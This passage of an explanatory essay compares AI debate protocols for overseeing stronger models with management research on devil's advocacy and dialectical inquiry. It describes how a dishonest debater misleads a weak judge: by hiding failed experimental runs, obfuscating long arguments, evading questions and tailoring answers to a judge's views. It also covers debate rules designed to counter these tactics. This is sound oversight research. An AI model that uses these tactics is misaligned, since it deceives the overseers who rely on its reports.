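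In the fourth row, the critic is slightly worse than the judge. The judge alone makes 17 mistakes and the critic 20, and they make 10 of these mistakes in the same cases. Only the critic is right in 7 cases, and only the judge in 10. If the judge adopts all the critic's verdicts, the judge's mistakes rise from 17 to 20. But if the judge adopts the critic's verdict in 6 of the 7 cases where only the critic is right, and in only 2 of the 10 where only the judge is right, the judge makes 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 mistakes, fewer than either makes alone.

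In general, let x be the number of cases in which only the critic is right, and y the number in which only the judge is. If the judge adopts the critic's verdict in a fraction a of the first and a fraction b of the second, the number of mistakes falls by

ax − by.

When the judge defers equally in both kinds of case, a equals b, and the critic helps only if it is the better classifier. When the judge can tell good reasons from bad ones, a is larger than b, and even a critic that is the worse classifier may help. The researchers concluded that both conditions must hold, but by this arithmetic either one may be enough. Their five pairings cannot settle the question, because in each pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed.

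Two programming problems show the difference checking makes. *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' forum post, describes a program that had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, s. The program refused a request only if s was smaller than the number of nodes, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Working alone, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that no tree with three nodes has a total below 5, and rejected the program.

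In the second problem, the program printed 4 for n = 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this case. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. This was typical of that judge. In a review of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 82% of those after consultancy but only 31% of those after debate.

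Even the judges who checked their critic's objections rarely did much better than the critic. The critic erred mostly by missing flaws, and a weaker judge is unlikely to find flaws that a stronger critic missed. Checking mainly protects a judge against invented objections, which were rare on the puzzles and more common on code.

When a judge can inspect a finished answer, one competent critic does about as well as a longer exchange, so the old finding holds there. More rounds may still be useful during training. The experiment did not include two advocates for rival answers, so it did not directly compare a critique with a counter-plan.

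### Dissenters who mean it

The critic in that experiment was free to agree, and it endorsed more than three-quarters of the solutions in the first row. A devil's advocate has to object regardless of what they think. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagrees.

In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes the first of two experiments on this, begun in 1998. Groups of four sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, choosing among eight ranges that ran from $1 to more than $525,000. Everyone initially favored an award below $150,000. Each participant then read messages that the experimenters had written in advance, as if from the other three members. Two always agreed with the participant.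 The third also agreed, argued sincerely for a high award, or made the identical argument after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter reported more thoughts of their own and gave both sides similar attention, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held. This suggests that an appointed critic can entrench the opinion they are supposed to test.

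*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first kind privately agreed with the majority and that the second privately believed the assigned position, but did not know what the third believed. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same prewritten comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any devil's advocate. Results did not differ among the three kinds of devil's advocate.

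The second kind is the most surprising, because the group knew that this person believed the objections. The person differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked by an experimenter to raise them. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since nothing they say can change that person's position, and that a role player does not show the courage of an actual dissenter.

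Because the words were identical, this is good evidence that people respond to more than the content of an objection. But the experiment measured the number and quality of people's ideas, and a judge who must choose between two answers has little use for more solutions.

Another experiment by Schulz-Hardt's team came closer to measuring judgment by testing whether groups sought information that supported the option they favoured. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports the results for 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced the bias towards supporting information more than devil's advocacy did, and the groups' confidence appeared to be an important part of the reason. Frey and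 Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their own research on groups, reported that an appointed critic does reduce the bias, though less than real disagreement does, which is a milder conclusion than Nemeth's.

The groups in the 2002 experiment did not follow a script, so their genuine dissenters may also have had better arguments. Someone who prefers another option has usually thought of reasons for it, while an appointed critic has to find some. Nemeth's experiments rule out this explanation, but in practice a company would benefit from the better arguments too.

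Assigned and sincere opposition can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these choices to form groups of three who either agreed or disagreed, and appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. Each group then made several decisions. The tendency to keep putting money into a losing course fell in groups that disagreed and also had a devil's advocate, perhaps because the role gives members who already have doubts permission to voice them.

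Nemeth accepts one substitute for a sincere dissenter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes investors who choose a stock and then spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, knowing they will have to answer questions about it. She thinks such serious effort can imitate sincere dissent, but ten minutes of playing devil's advocate cannot.

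### What sincerity could mean for a model

A model told to argue one side of a debate has no career to risk and may argue the other side in the next debate. Researchers can still measure two things that resemble sincerity: whether the model would have given the same answer without an assigned side, and whether it objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied the first of these. The researchers put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent, and treated each model's usual answer as its prior belief. The models then debated one another from both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude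 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they had said before. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the arguments against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying often does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for models.

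The judge probably had opinions of its own, which could explain the difference in wins more simply. It chose the same side in about 85% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. Suppose the judge shares a debater's belief on 80% of questions and ignores the arguments. The debater will win 80% of debates when it argues for its belief and 20% when it argues against it, even if its arguments are equally good in both cases. GPT-5's ratings make this explanation more plausible, because they show no general decline in quality when a model argues against its belief.

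The experiment also shows that letting a model pick its side, as Kenton and colleagues did in their open debates, does not guarantee sincerity. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's, the models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their earlier answer without a description of the judge.

The second measure, whether objections track errors, gives clearer results. In the first row of the table above, about 26% of the solutions were wrong. The critic objected to 23% of all solutions, and 85% of its objections concerned wrong ones. When it agreed, the solution was wrong only 9% of the time. A judge could learn much from the critic's verdict without reading its reasons. A devil's advocate who objected to every solution would be right about 26% of the time, and the judge would learn nothing from the fact that it objected.

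This is a practical reason to prefer a critic who may agree, and it does not depend on how people feel about role-playing. In this respect the older preference for sincere dissent carries over, but Nemeth's psychological explanation for it may not. In their later experiment on unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues assigned opposite sides to two copies of one model, and about a third of the people who began with the wrong answer still changed their minds. Assigned opposition evidently did not entrench these readers, though they also had less reason to defend their first opinion than people who have just announced it to a group.

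Researchers could test the explanation by repeating Nemeth's design with AI. Every participant would read the same objection from a model. The experimenters would tell half of them that the model had reached this view itself, and the rest that it had been instructed to object. If the first group considered both sides more evenly, sincerity would matter to judges of AI debate as it did to Nemeth's groups. If the two groups responded alike, designers could concentrate on whether the critic is usually right.

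### Who speaks last

Schweiger and Finger warned in 1984 that the order of the reports might have distorted earlier comparisons of the two management methods. Order could also distort sequential AI debates, where the second debater reads the first debater's statement before writing its own. If each has three turns, the second can answer all three of the first debater's statements, but the first can answer only two of the second's.

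Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates between each pair of their four models to test whether speaking order gave an advantage. If order had no effect, the second speaker would have won about 145 debates per pair, and seldom more than 162. The second speaker won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where one debater was so much stronger that order may have mattered less.

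The design probably exaggerates the advantage of speaking second. The first speaker always chose its side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with it, and it often switched to the opinion it expected the judge to hold. But the actual judge was told to be objective and did not play that character. The first speaker therefore often argued against its own belief for no benefit and left the second speaker with the side that models found more natural, and some of the second speaker's wins may have come from having that easier side. The experiment also used only one judge and questions with no correct answers, so it does not show how much speaking order would lead a person to accept a false answer.

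Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply. In each round, both debaters write their statements without seeing each other's until the round is over. The judge still reads one statement before the other, so the experimenters also present the transcript in both orders. For their later experiment, Carro and colleagues made 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims in this way, citing the second speaker's advantage.

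Having the judge read each debate in both orders does more than alternating who speaks first. Suppose an impartial judge would side with the honest debater 70% of the time, and speaking second adds ten percentage points to a debater's chances. The honest debater then wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. Alternating gives the correct average of 70%, which is enough for measuring accuracy, but in training the dishonest debater still gets extra reward whenever it speaks second. If the judge reads both orders and the debaters split the point when the verdicts conflict, speaking second brings no extra reward.

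Swapping the order of the debaters' statements works only for simultaneous debates, because in a sequential debate the replies would come before the statements they answer. The swap is also easier with a model as judge, since experimenters can show the second order to a fresh copy of the model. A human judge would remember the debate from the first reading, so experimenters need a second person.

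When debaters write simultaneously, neither can answer what the other writes in the last round, so either can save a false claim for the end. Experimenters could tell the judge to disregard any claim that first appears in that round.

An AI critic, like a devil's advocate, could owe some of its influence to having the last word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares a short version, in which the critic spoke last, with a full debate, in which the proposer could reply and both spoke in the final round. The verdicts hardly changed, so the critic's influence in that experiment did not depend on the proposer being unable to reply. The old concern about speaking order applies to AI debates, but it is a stronger objection to sequential debates between two advocates than to a single critique.

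### Clues that only one side holds

An appointed critic faces a harder task in a hidden profile, because groups tend to neglect clues that only one member holds, as Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) note in *Information sampling and group decision making*. For example, three detectives may all know that the gardener had quarrelled with the victim, while only one knows that the gardener caught the six o'clock train and only another knows that the victim was alive at seven. They will accuse the gardener unless both facts come up. A critic who knows neither fact can still ask how they know that the gardener was at the scene.

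*Uncovering hidden profiles* gave teams a task of this kind, a murder mystery devised by the psychologist Stasser. According to Roberto (2012), one of the researchers, some teams worked under the ordinary instructions, while in others one member had the job of questioning assumptions, probing lines of thinking and encouraging people to think differently. Teams with this devil's advocate made better decisions than teams in free discussion, though the researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Business Standard's *Book Extract* is more sceptical about small groups in general. It agrees that a devil's advocate whom the group directs to disclose private information should, in theory, help a great deal, but finds that research on devil's advocacy gives only mixed support.

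In many AI debates, both debaters have read the same story, so this problem does not arise between them. It does arise when the model under review has done work that its critic has not seen. Suppose a model runs an experiment forty times, gets one good result and reports only that one. A critic that sees only the report can ask how many runs there were, but cannot tell whether the answer is true.

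The detectives succeed or fail together, so a good question is usually enough to get one of them to share the fact about the train. But a debater who gains by winning has a reason not to mention the other 39 attempts. The finding on devil's advocacy therefore probably does not apply to opponents with private evidence. A critic facing such an opponent needs the experiment's records, which would give both sides the same evidence.

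## Bringing hidden assumptions to the surface

Records help a critic find evidence that an opponent has withheld. But even when everyone has all the evidence, a plan can fail because it depends on a belief nobody has stated. Mason designed dialectical inquiry to expose such beliefs, and an opposing AI debater might do the same for a judge.

### What planners mean by an assumption

To planners, an assumption is an unstated claim that a plan depends on. They can test whether a plan depends on a claim by supposing the claim is false and checking whether the plan still makes sense. For example, building a second plant makes no sense if the product will be obsolete in five years, so the case for building it assumes that the product will last, even if the planning staff never wrote that down.

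Other faults call for different remedies. If the staff write that sales rose 12% last year when they rose 8%, anyone with the accounts can correct the factual error. If they leave out the cost of training new workers, adding the missing consideration may or may not change the decision. If they note that sales rose after an advertising campaign and conclude that the campaign caused the rise, the inference is flawed.

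A flawed inference is the hardest of these to tell apart from a hidden assumption, because adding a premise can repair it. Here the premise would be that nothing else could have raised sales. The two differ mostly in how a critic responds. A critic who calls the reasoning bad gives the managers grounds to reject the report, while one who states the missing premise gives them something to investigate. Exposing an assumption shows only where a plan could fail, so the premise may still turn out to be true.

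### Mason's field study and the method that followed

The executives Mason studied were already divided into two camps and had to decide before they could test their opposing views. According to Simko, they believed they were arguing about operating figures such as profit and return on investment. But Mason could use every one of those figures to support either side's plan, so they were really disagreeing about assumptions. Mason added no new evidence during the debate, so whatever the executives learned from it came from seeing the same figures interpreted in two ways.

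This was a favourable case for the method. Each camp already held the beliefs that the other had overlooked, so Mason only had to state the opposing assumptions, not discover them. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these assumptions would have come up in an ordinary meeting.

Most plans do not come with a rival camp, so Mason, Mitroff and Emshoff developed a way to construct one. *Assumptional Analysis*, which Mitroff and Emshoff published with Ralph Kilmann in 1979, divides the work into uncovering assumptions, analysing their effect and challenging them. The planners work backwards from the plan. They ask what would have to be true of customers, competitors, suppliers and lenders for this to be the right plan, then rate each answer for its importance to the plan and for how certain they are of it. For the second plant, the ratings out of ten might look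 like this:

| Assumption behind the plan to build | Importance | Certainty | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers will stay | 9 | 4 | They came only because a competitor was closed |
| The product will need the same machines in ten years | 8 | 3 | A redesign will make the machines useless |
| The town can supply enough workers | 6 | 8 | The company will have to recruit elsewhere |
| Borrowing will stay cheap | 5 | 6 | Interest rates will rise |

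The planners focus on the assumptions they rate as important but uncertain, here the ones about the customers and the machines. They negate both and ask what the company should do if the negations are true. The company should probably run a night shift for now and spend the money on the redesign, so that becomes the counter-plan.

After the two sides have debated, the whole group pools the assumptions that mattered most. In *Dialectical Approach*, the group then drops those it finds unacceptable. Where two assumptions compete, it either rewords them until both sides can accept them or devises a simple test. In this case, the managers could ask the new customers where they used to buy.

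Planners using this method will not list an assumption that never occurs to them or challenge one that they all wrongly rate as certain. An opponent with a different view of the business may notice both kinds, which is a reason to involve another person or, in AI debate, another debater.

### Four premises for AI debate

Suppose that an AI gives an answer that depends on a false assumption. For debate to expose the assumption to the judge, four things must be true:

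1. The opposing debater knows which assumption is weak.
2. The opposing debater gains by naming it.
3. The opposing debater can state it in terms that the judge can check.
4. The judge can tell that the answer depends on it.

The zero-sum scoring that Irving and colleagues proposed usually makes the second premise true, but not when both sides need the same assumption. In the story of the ship, one debater blames mutiny and the other blames fuel, but both assume that the captain made the decision to turn back. If the ship's owners had ordered it by radio, neither debater would gain by saying so. A devil's advocate could point this out because it has no answer of its own to defend, which is an advantage over two-sided debate.

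Experiments with human debaters show how hard it can be to meet the third premise. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, using puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early, free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them.

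Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made statements that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater had no false statement to attack, because the error was in the hidden assumption that this was a sensible way to divide the problem. Dishonest debaters also avoided questions. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

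Barnes and colleagues responded by limiting each round to one disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, later claiming to have meant whatever suited them. The next remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment when it made a statement. The copy has no access to the later debate. If it answers that its argument requires ice of even density, the opponent is committed to that assumption. If it answers the opposite, the honest debater can quote the contradiction later. Researchers can copy a language model exactly, but with people they had to use substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

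*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes another rule, for true statements with a misleading implication. Each round includes the question of which answer the statements support, so a debater can challenge the step from the statements to the conclusion, including any hidden assumption in it. The researchers thought that cross-examination helped, but they based this on their own experience of the debates, not on a controlled comparison. Their work suggests that good rules can do much to make the third premise hold.

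Rules help less with the fourth. In one of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the widest disagreement about any single step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable to expect. A judge can also overlook a decisive objection, as gpt-oss-20B did when it accepted a program after the critic had pointed out the exact input that made the program fail.

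### Flaws that neither debater can find

The first premise can fail even when the debaters are equally capable, because the opponent may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it has many steps, only a few of them are false, and neither debater knows which.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can run a standard test that reliably shows the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore none at all. At least one of the two claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always say which one could factor the number, and no known method does that in a practical amount of time.

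The same trick works in ordinary logic. A debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which one is wrong. The debater can split each assertion again with a new uncertain statement, and only one of the resulting four is false. After eight rounds there are 256 assertions, and as far as the opponent can tell, each has a 1 in 256 chance of being the false one.

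Random checking hardly helps a judge find a single false step in a long argument. If one of an argument's 200 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 190 for a 95% chance. If the judge initially thinks the argument is 50% likely to be sound, ten checks that find no error raise that only to about 51%. But if every unsound argument had at least 40 false steps out of 200, ten checks would expose one about 90% of the time.

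The planners' ratings can also hide risk that is spread over many assumptions. Suppose a plan depends on 200 independent assumptions, each with a 99.5% chance of being true. A planner would reasonably rate each one as almost certain, so none would stand out for challenge. Yet the chance that all 200 hold is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Mason's method works best when a plan's risk comes from a few doubtful assumptions.

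Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They found no feature that would let a judge recognise these arguments, because honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. The evidence is informal, because they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Physics questions also leave less room for judgment than business plans do. But they found the problem in debates between people, so it does not require superhuman debaters.

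One remedy is to make the debater write out the whole argument and check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 explanatory post, points out that this is often impractical because an AI may reach a conclusion through a short argument that only another AI could follow, while a version that people can follow is too long to produce. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem by following only one path through the argument.

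### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely claims are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
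2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then divides the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure from his earlier estimate, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses when it is in the other.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, usually where she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that claim and Bob's estimate for it.
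6. When the claim is simple enough, the judge decides it. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last estimate was from the verdict and whether she named the right direction.

In the earlier example of a number with two prime factors, Alice might claim that it has none. Bob knows from the standard test that it has factors, but he cannot find them, so he gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing the smaller one. Alice then has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose a half to attack and might have chosen the wrong one.

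This reasoning creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose the number is prime but Bob claims it has a factor. He can spread this error across smaller ranges by giving each half a 50% chance of containing a factor, each quarter 25%, and so on. After eight divisions, his estimate for any remaining range is wrong by less than half a percentage point, although his original answer was completely wrong.

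Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable. Suppose that the answer to each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A division of the question is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

for every small or large ε and however the errors are related. A low ρ means that slight doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob gains more than she has lost along the way.

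The other main condition is that Alice must be able to correctly answer every smaller claim she introduces. If she meets both conditions, she can earn a guaranteed reward by telling the truth. If she lies, Bob can keep her reward low even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejection, and an honest Alice may lose if every argument she can find is unstable.

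The guarantee also covers only average results over many questions, not each question separately. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the proof's bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ when Alice makes q claims at a time. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in the original version contained a mistake that came from the definition of stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected it, and the definition above is from the July 2026 revision.

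### Arguments that depend on every step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent object that an argument is unstable. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, but now she says which of them are true. She loses at once if Bob shows that a few wrong answers would change her conclusion too easily. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they continue with that one until the judge can decide.

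To measure how easily the conclusion would change, Bob gives each answer a weight. He chooses the weights so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible. He then picks answers with probabilities proportional to their weights, so each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false answer if the conclusion is wrong.

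Suppose Alice says that most of 99 studies support the use of a drug. The result depends on how many supporting studies she counts:

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false claim, if the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
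| All 200 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 200 | at least 0.5% |

If Alice has to divide her claims three times, and each division is like the one with 66 supporting studies, Bob has at least a 1 in 59 chance of catching a lie in any one debate. Repeating the debate about 175 times would give him a 95% chance of catching it, even though the full argument has 99³, or nearly a million, end points. If each division had 50 supporting studies instead, his chance in one debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

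This protocol uses the same kind of stable argument as the earlier one but offers a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses the judge only as a source of answers can work with substantially fewer questions. Under that condition, better debate rules cannot help with an argument that depends on every one of a very large number of steps. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

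Managers could use the same objection. A critic who cannot say which of a plan's fifteen assumptions will fail can still point out that the plan needs all fifteen to hold. The planners would then have to find a version that still works if a few of them fail, such as one that uses a short lease instead of a new building.

But neither protocol does quite what Mason wanted. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can win without anyone learning which step was false, so the judge may reject a bad plan and still not know how to improve it. Both protocols also assume that everyone accepts the step from the smaller claims to the conclusion. An unstated assumption is part of that step, and a debater has to state it as a claim before Bob can doubt it or the judge can check it. If the judge shares a mistaken assumption, the final check will only confirm it.

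The evidence for both protocols is still mathematical. The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves training language models this way to future work, and Li and colleagues present proofs but no experiments. Nobody knows how often honest arguments about research, medicine or business are stable enough. An experiment could begin by having models defend correct answers to questions in these fields and measuring ρ for their arguments.

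### Scoring what a debate exposes

Experiments on AI debate seldom measure whether the judge learned what was wrong with an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) counted how many of six language models chose the right side after reading debates about whether a particular person was responsible for a crime. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* base the verdict solely on whether the first player's original answer is correct. This makes sense if the aim is to train a model to give correct answers. But when the first player's answer is wrong, the opponent deserves to win under these instructions whether it names the real fault or an imaginary one.

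Barnes and colleagues came closer by looking at whether the honest debater could direct attention to the flawed part of an argument. They used this to improve their rules but did not score it. The researchers who tested single critics on code also reviewed how often a judge did its own checking, which measures the judge's effort rather than what it discovered.

Schweiger's 1986 panel rated groups' assumptions separately from their recommendations, which suggests a better measure. Experimenters could write arguments for wrong answers that each depend on one unstated false assumption, and mix these with sound arguments of similar length. After each debate, the judge would give a verdict and list the claims on which the first debater's answer depends. Raters who did not know which procedure the judge had used would then record whether the list included the planted assumption. They would rate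 the other items as the panel did, after negating each one to check that the answer depends on it. Planting an assumption reduces the risk that raters will reward a list for being well written.

Such scores would also show which premise had failed. Suppose that judges reject 70 of 100 wrong answers but list the planted assumption in only 40 of those 70. In the other 30, they were right for some other reason, perhaps because the first debater sounded evasive. Suppose also that the opponent named the assumption in 60 of the 100 debates, but 15 of the judges in those debates left it off their lists. Those 15 judges failed to see that it mattered. For the other 40 debates, the researchers could question the opponent afterwards to find out whether it missed the assumption or chose not to mention it.

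Nobody can name the false step in an obfuscated argument, so a list would be the wrong measure. The experimenters could instead ask judges for the probability that at least one step is false. If the debate has helped, judges will give higher probabilities for arguments with a planted error than for sound ones of the same length.

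## Satisfaction, acceptance and confidence

Experimenters can ask judges what they thought of a debate and how sure they are of the verdict. Management researchers asked their groups similar questions, and the answers seemed to count against formal opposition. In Schweiger's 1986 and 1989 studies, groups accepted their decisions less after arguing, and in the 1986 study they were also less satisfied than consensus groups.

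These answers mix enjoyment of the meeting, acceptance of its decision, willingness to work with the same people again, and confidence that the decision is right. A manager may have any one of these without the others. Someone who argued against the second plant and lost may have enjoyed the argument and may help to build the plant, yet still think it a mistake. Only confidence can be checked against whether the decision was right. If a judge is 80% sure of each of 100 verdicts, about 80 of them should be right.

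The old questionnaires often combined these attitudes. Simko used items from Schweiger and Sandberg's research. The "satisfaction" score averaged responses to two statements, that working with the group was enjoyable and that the respondent would work with it again. The "commitment" score combined commitment to the group's recommendations with satisfaction with them. Simko did not ask respondents how likely the plan was to succeed, so the scores don't directly measure confidence.

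### Does consensus please people more?

Chanin and Simko gave their groups the 1986 questionnaire and expected the same result as in 1986, but found the reverse. In their abstract, they report that satisfaction was higher with dialectical inquiry than with either devil's advocacy or consensus. In their findings section, however, they report that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both satisfied people more than consensus did. They published no satisfaction scores that would show which version is correct. They also wrote that students and managers found dialectical inquiry "exhilarating", especially the structured debate.

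The student half of this experiment is probably the pilot study in Simko's dissertation. Both had 64 students and the same four conditions. Simko predicted that consensus groups in the pilot would be more satisfied, but reports only that the results did not support this, which is a weaker result than finding that they were less satisfied.

Simko reports scores for the three main experiments. Besides dialectical inquiry and consensus, these included a variant in which the two halves of a group exchanged plans, and control groups with no set procedure. Scores run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so lower scores are more favourable.

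| Participants and score | Plan exchange | Dialectical inquiry | Consensus | No procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, satisfaction | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.43 |
| MBA students, satisfaction | 1.19 | 1.11 | 2.50 | 1.63 |
| Managers, satisfaction | 1.13 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Managers, commitment | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Managers, re-evaluation of assumptions | 1.31 | 1.88 | 3.33 | 4.25 |

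Consensus did not come out ahead in any of the three groups. Simko found no meaningful difference between the methods among the undergraduates. The MBA students were more satisfied with both dialectical methods than with consensus. Among the managers, dialectical inquiry and consensus did not differ significantly.

The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The MBA students and managers formed only two groups for each procedure, and Simko counted each person's two answers as separate observations. The seven MBA students in the consensus condition also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.67 on a five-point scale, so one group that got on badly could have produced their poor average.

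Simko suggested that the MBA students and managers might have felt free to argue because their groups lasted only one day. The undergraduates worked together for about 14 weeks, and Simko thought this familiarity might have evened out their attitudes. If either explanation is right, the discomfort of arguing depends partly on having to face the same people afterwards.

*Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) also supports the original finding. It compared dialectical inquiry with constructive consensus in groups that met online over several sessions. The consensus groups accepted their decisions more and were more willing to work together again. The dialectical groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no more effective.

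The studies cast doubt on whether people are generally more satisfied with consensus than with argument. The findings on perceived scrutiny are more consistent, with Schweiger's managers, Simko's MBA students and managers, and Fjermestad's online groups all reporting more scrutiny when they argued.

People can also be content with a decision they have hardly examined. The managers in Simko's consensus groups enjoyed working together and stood by their plans, but on average they leaned towards disagreeing that the group had re-evaluated its assumptions. Among the undergraduates, satisfaction did not reflect performance. In the third year of the game, firms that used dialectical inquiry made each unit for significantly less than consensus firms ($12.82 against $13.49), but members of both were about equally satisfied.

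### Arguing for the other side's plan

Simko devised the plan exchange to keep the benefits of opposition without the ill feeling. Each half of the group writes a plan and gives the other half its recommendations but not its assumptions. Each half then argues for the plan it has received, so it has to work out what assumptions would support that plan. After the debate, both halves reveal their original assumptions, and the group compares them with the ones that came up in the debate.

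The dissertation's abstract reports significantly less perceived conflict under this procedure than under dialectical inquiry. This claim is based on a questionnaire that Simko gave only to the undergraduates, and it measured how people handle disagreement rather than how much disagreement there was. Members of dialectical groups averaged 8.3 on its scale for competitive behaviour, compared with 4.1 for groups that exchanged plans and 4.3 for consensus groups. But the dialectical groups were told to try to win, so their answers may partly reflect that instruction.

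Simko also measured the gap between the two halves' proposals before each debate. In the groups that exchanged plans, the average difference in proposed budgets for plant fell from about $60,000 in the first year to $21,000 in the third. In the dialectical groups it stayed near $90,000, partly because one half had to write a counter-plan. Simko took the narrowing gap as a sign of falling conflict. It could equally mean that the two halves had started to propose much the same plan, which would leave them little to debate.

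The managers preferred the exchange to ordinary dialectical inquiry, and their firms were no less profitable. They probably preferred it because people find it easier to hear criticism of a plan they are not defending as their own. A judge in an AI debate has written neither case, and so has no pride of authorship for an exchange to remove.

### Language models as critics in human groups

Recent experiments have put an AI critic into groups of people. These experiments are closer to the old studies of devil's advocacy than to AI debate, because the people still discuss the question and decide together. One also made it possible to compare how members felt with how often their group was right.

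In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had groups of three predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member read a defendant's profile and made a prediction. They then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case by chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on a biased sample. It was right on 66% of test cases overall, but only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few earlier crimes.

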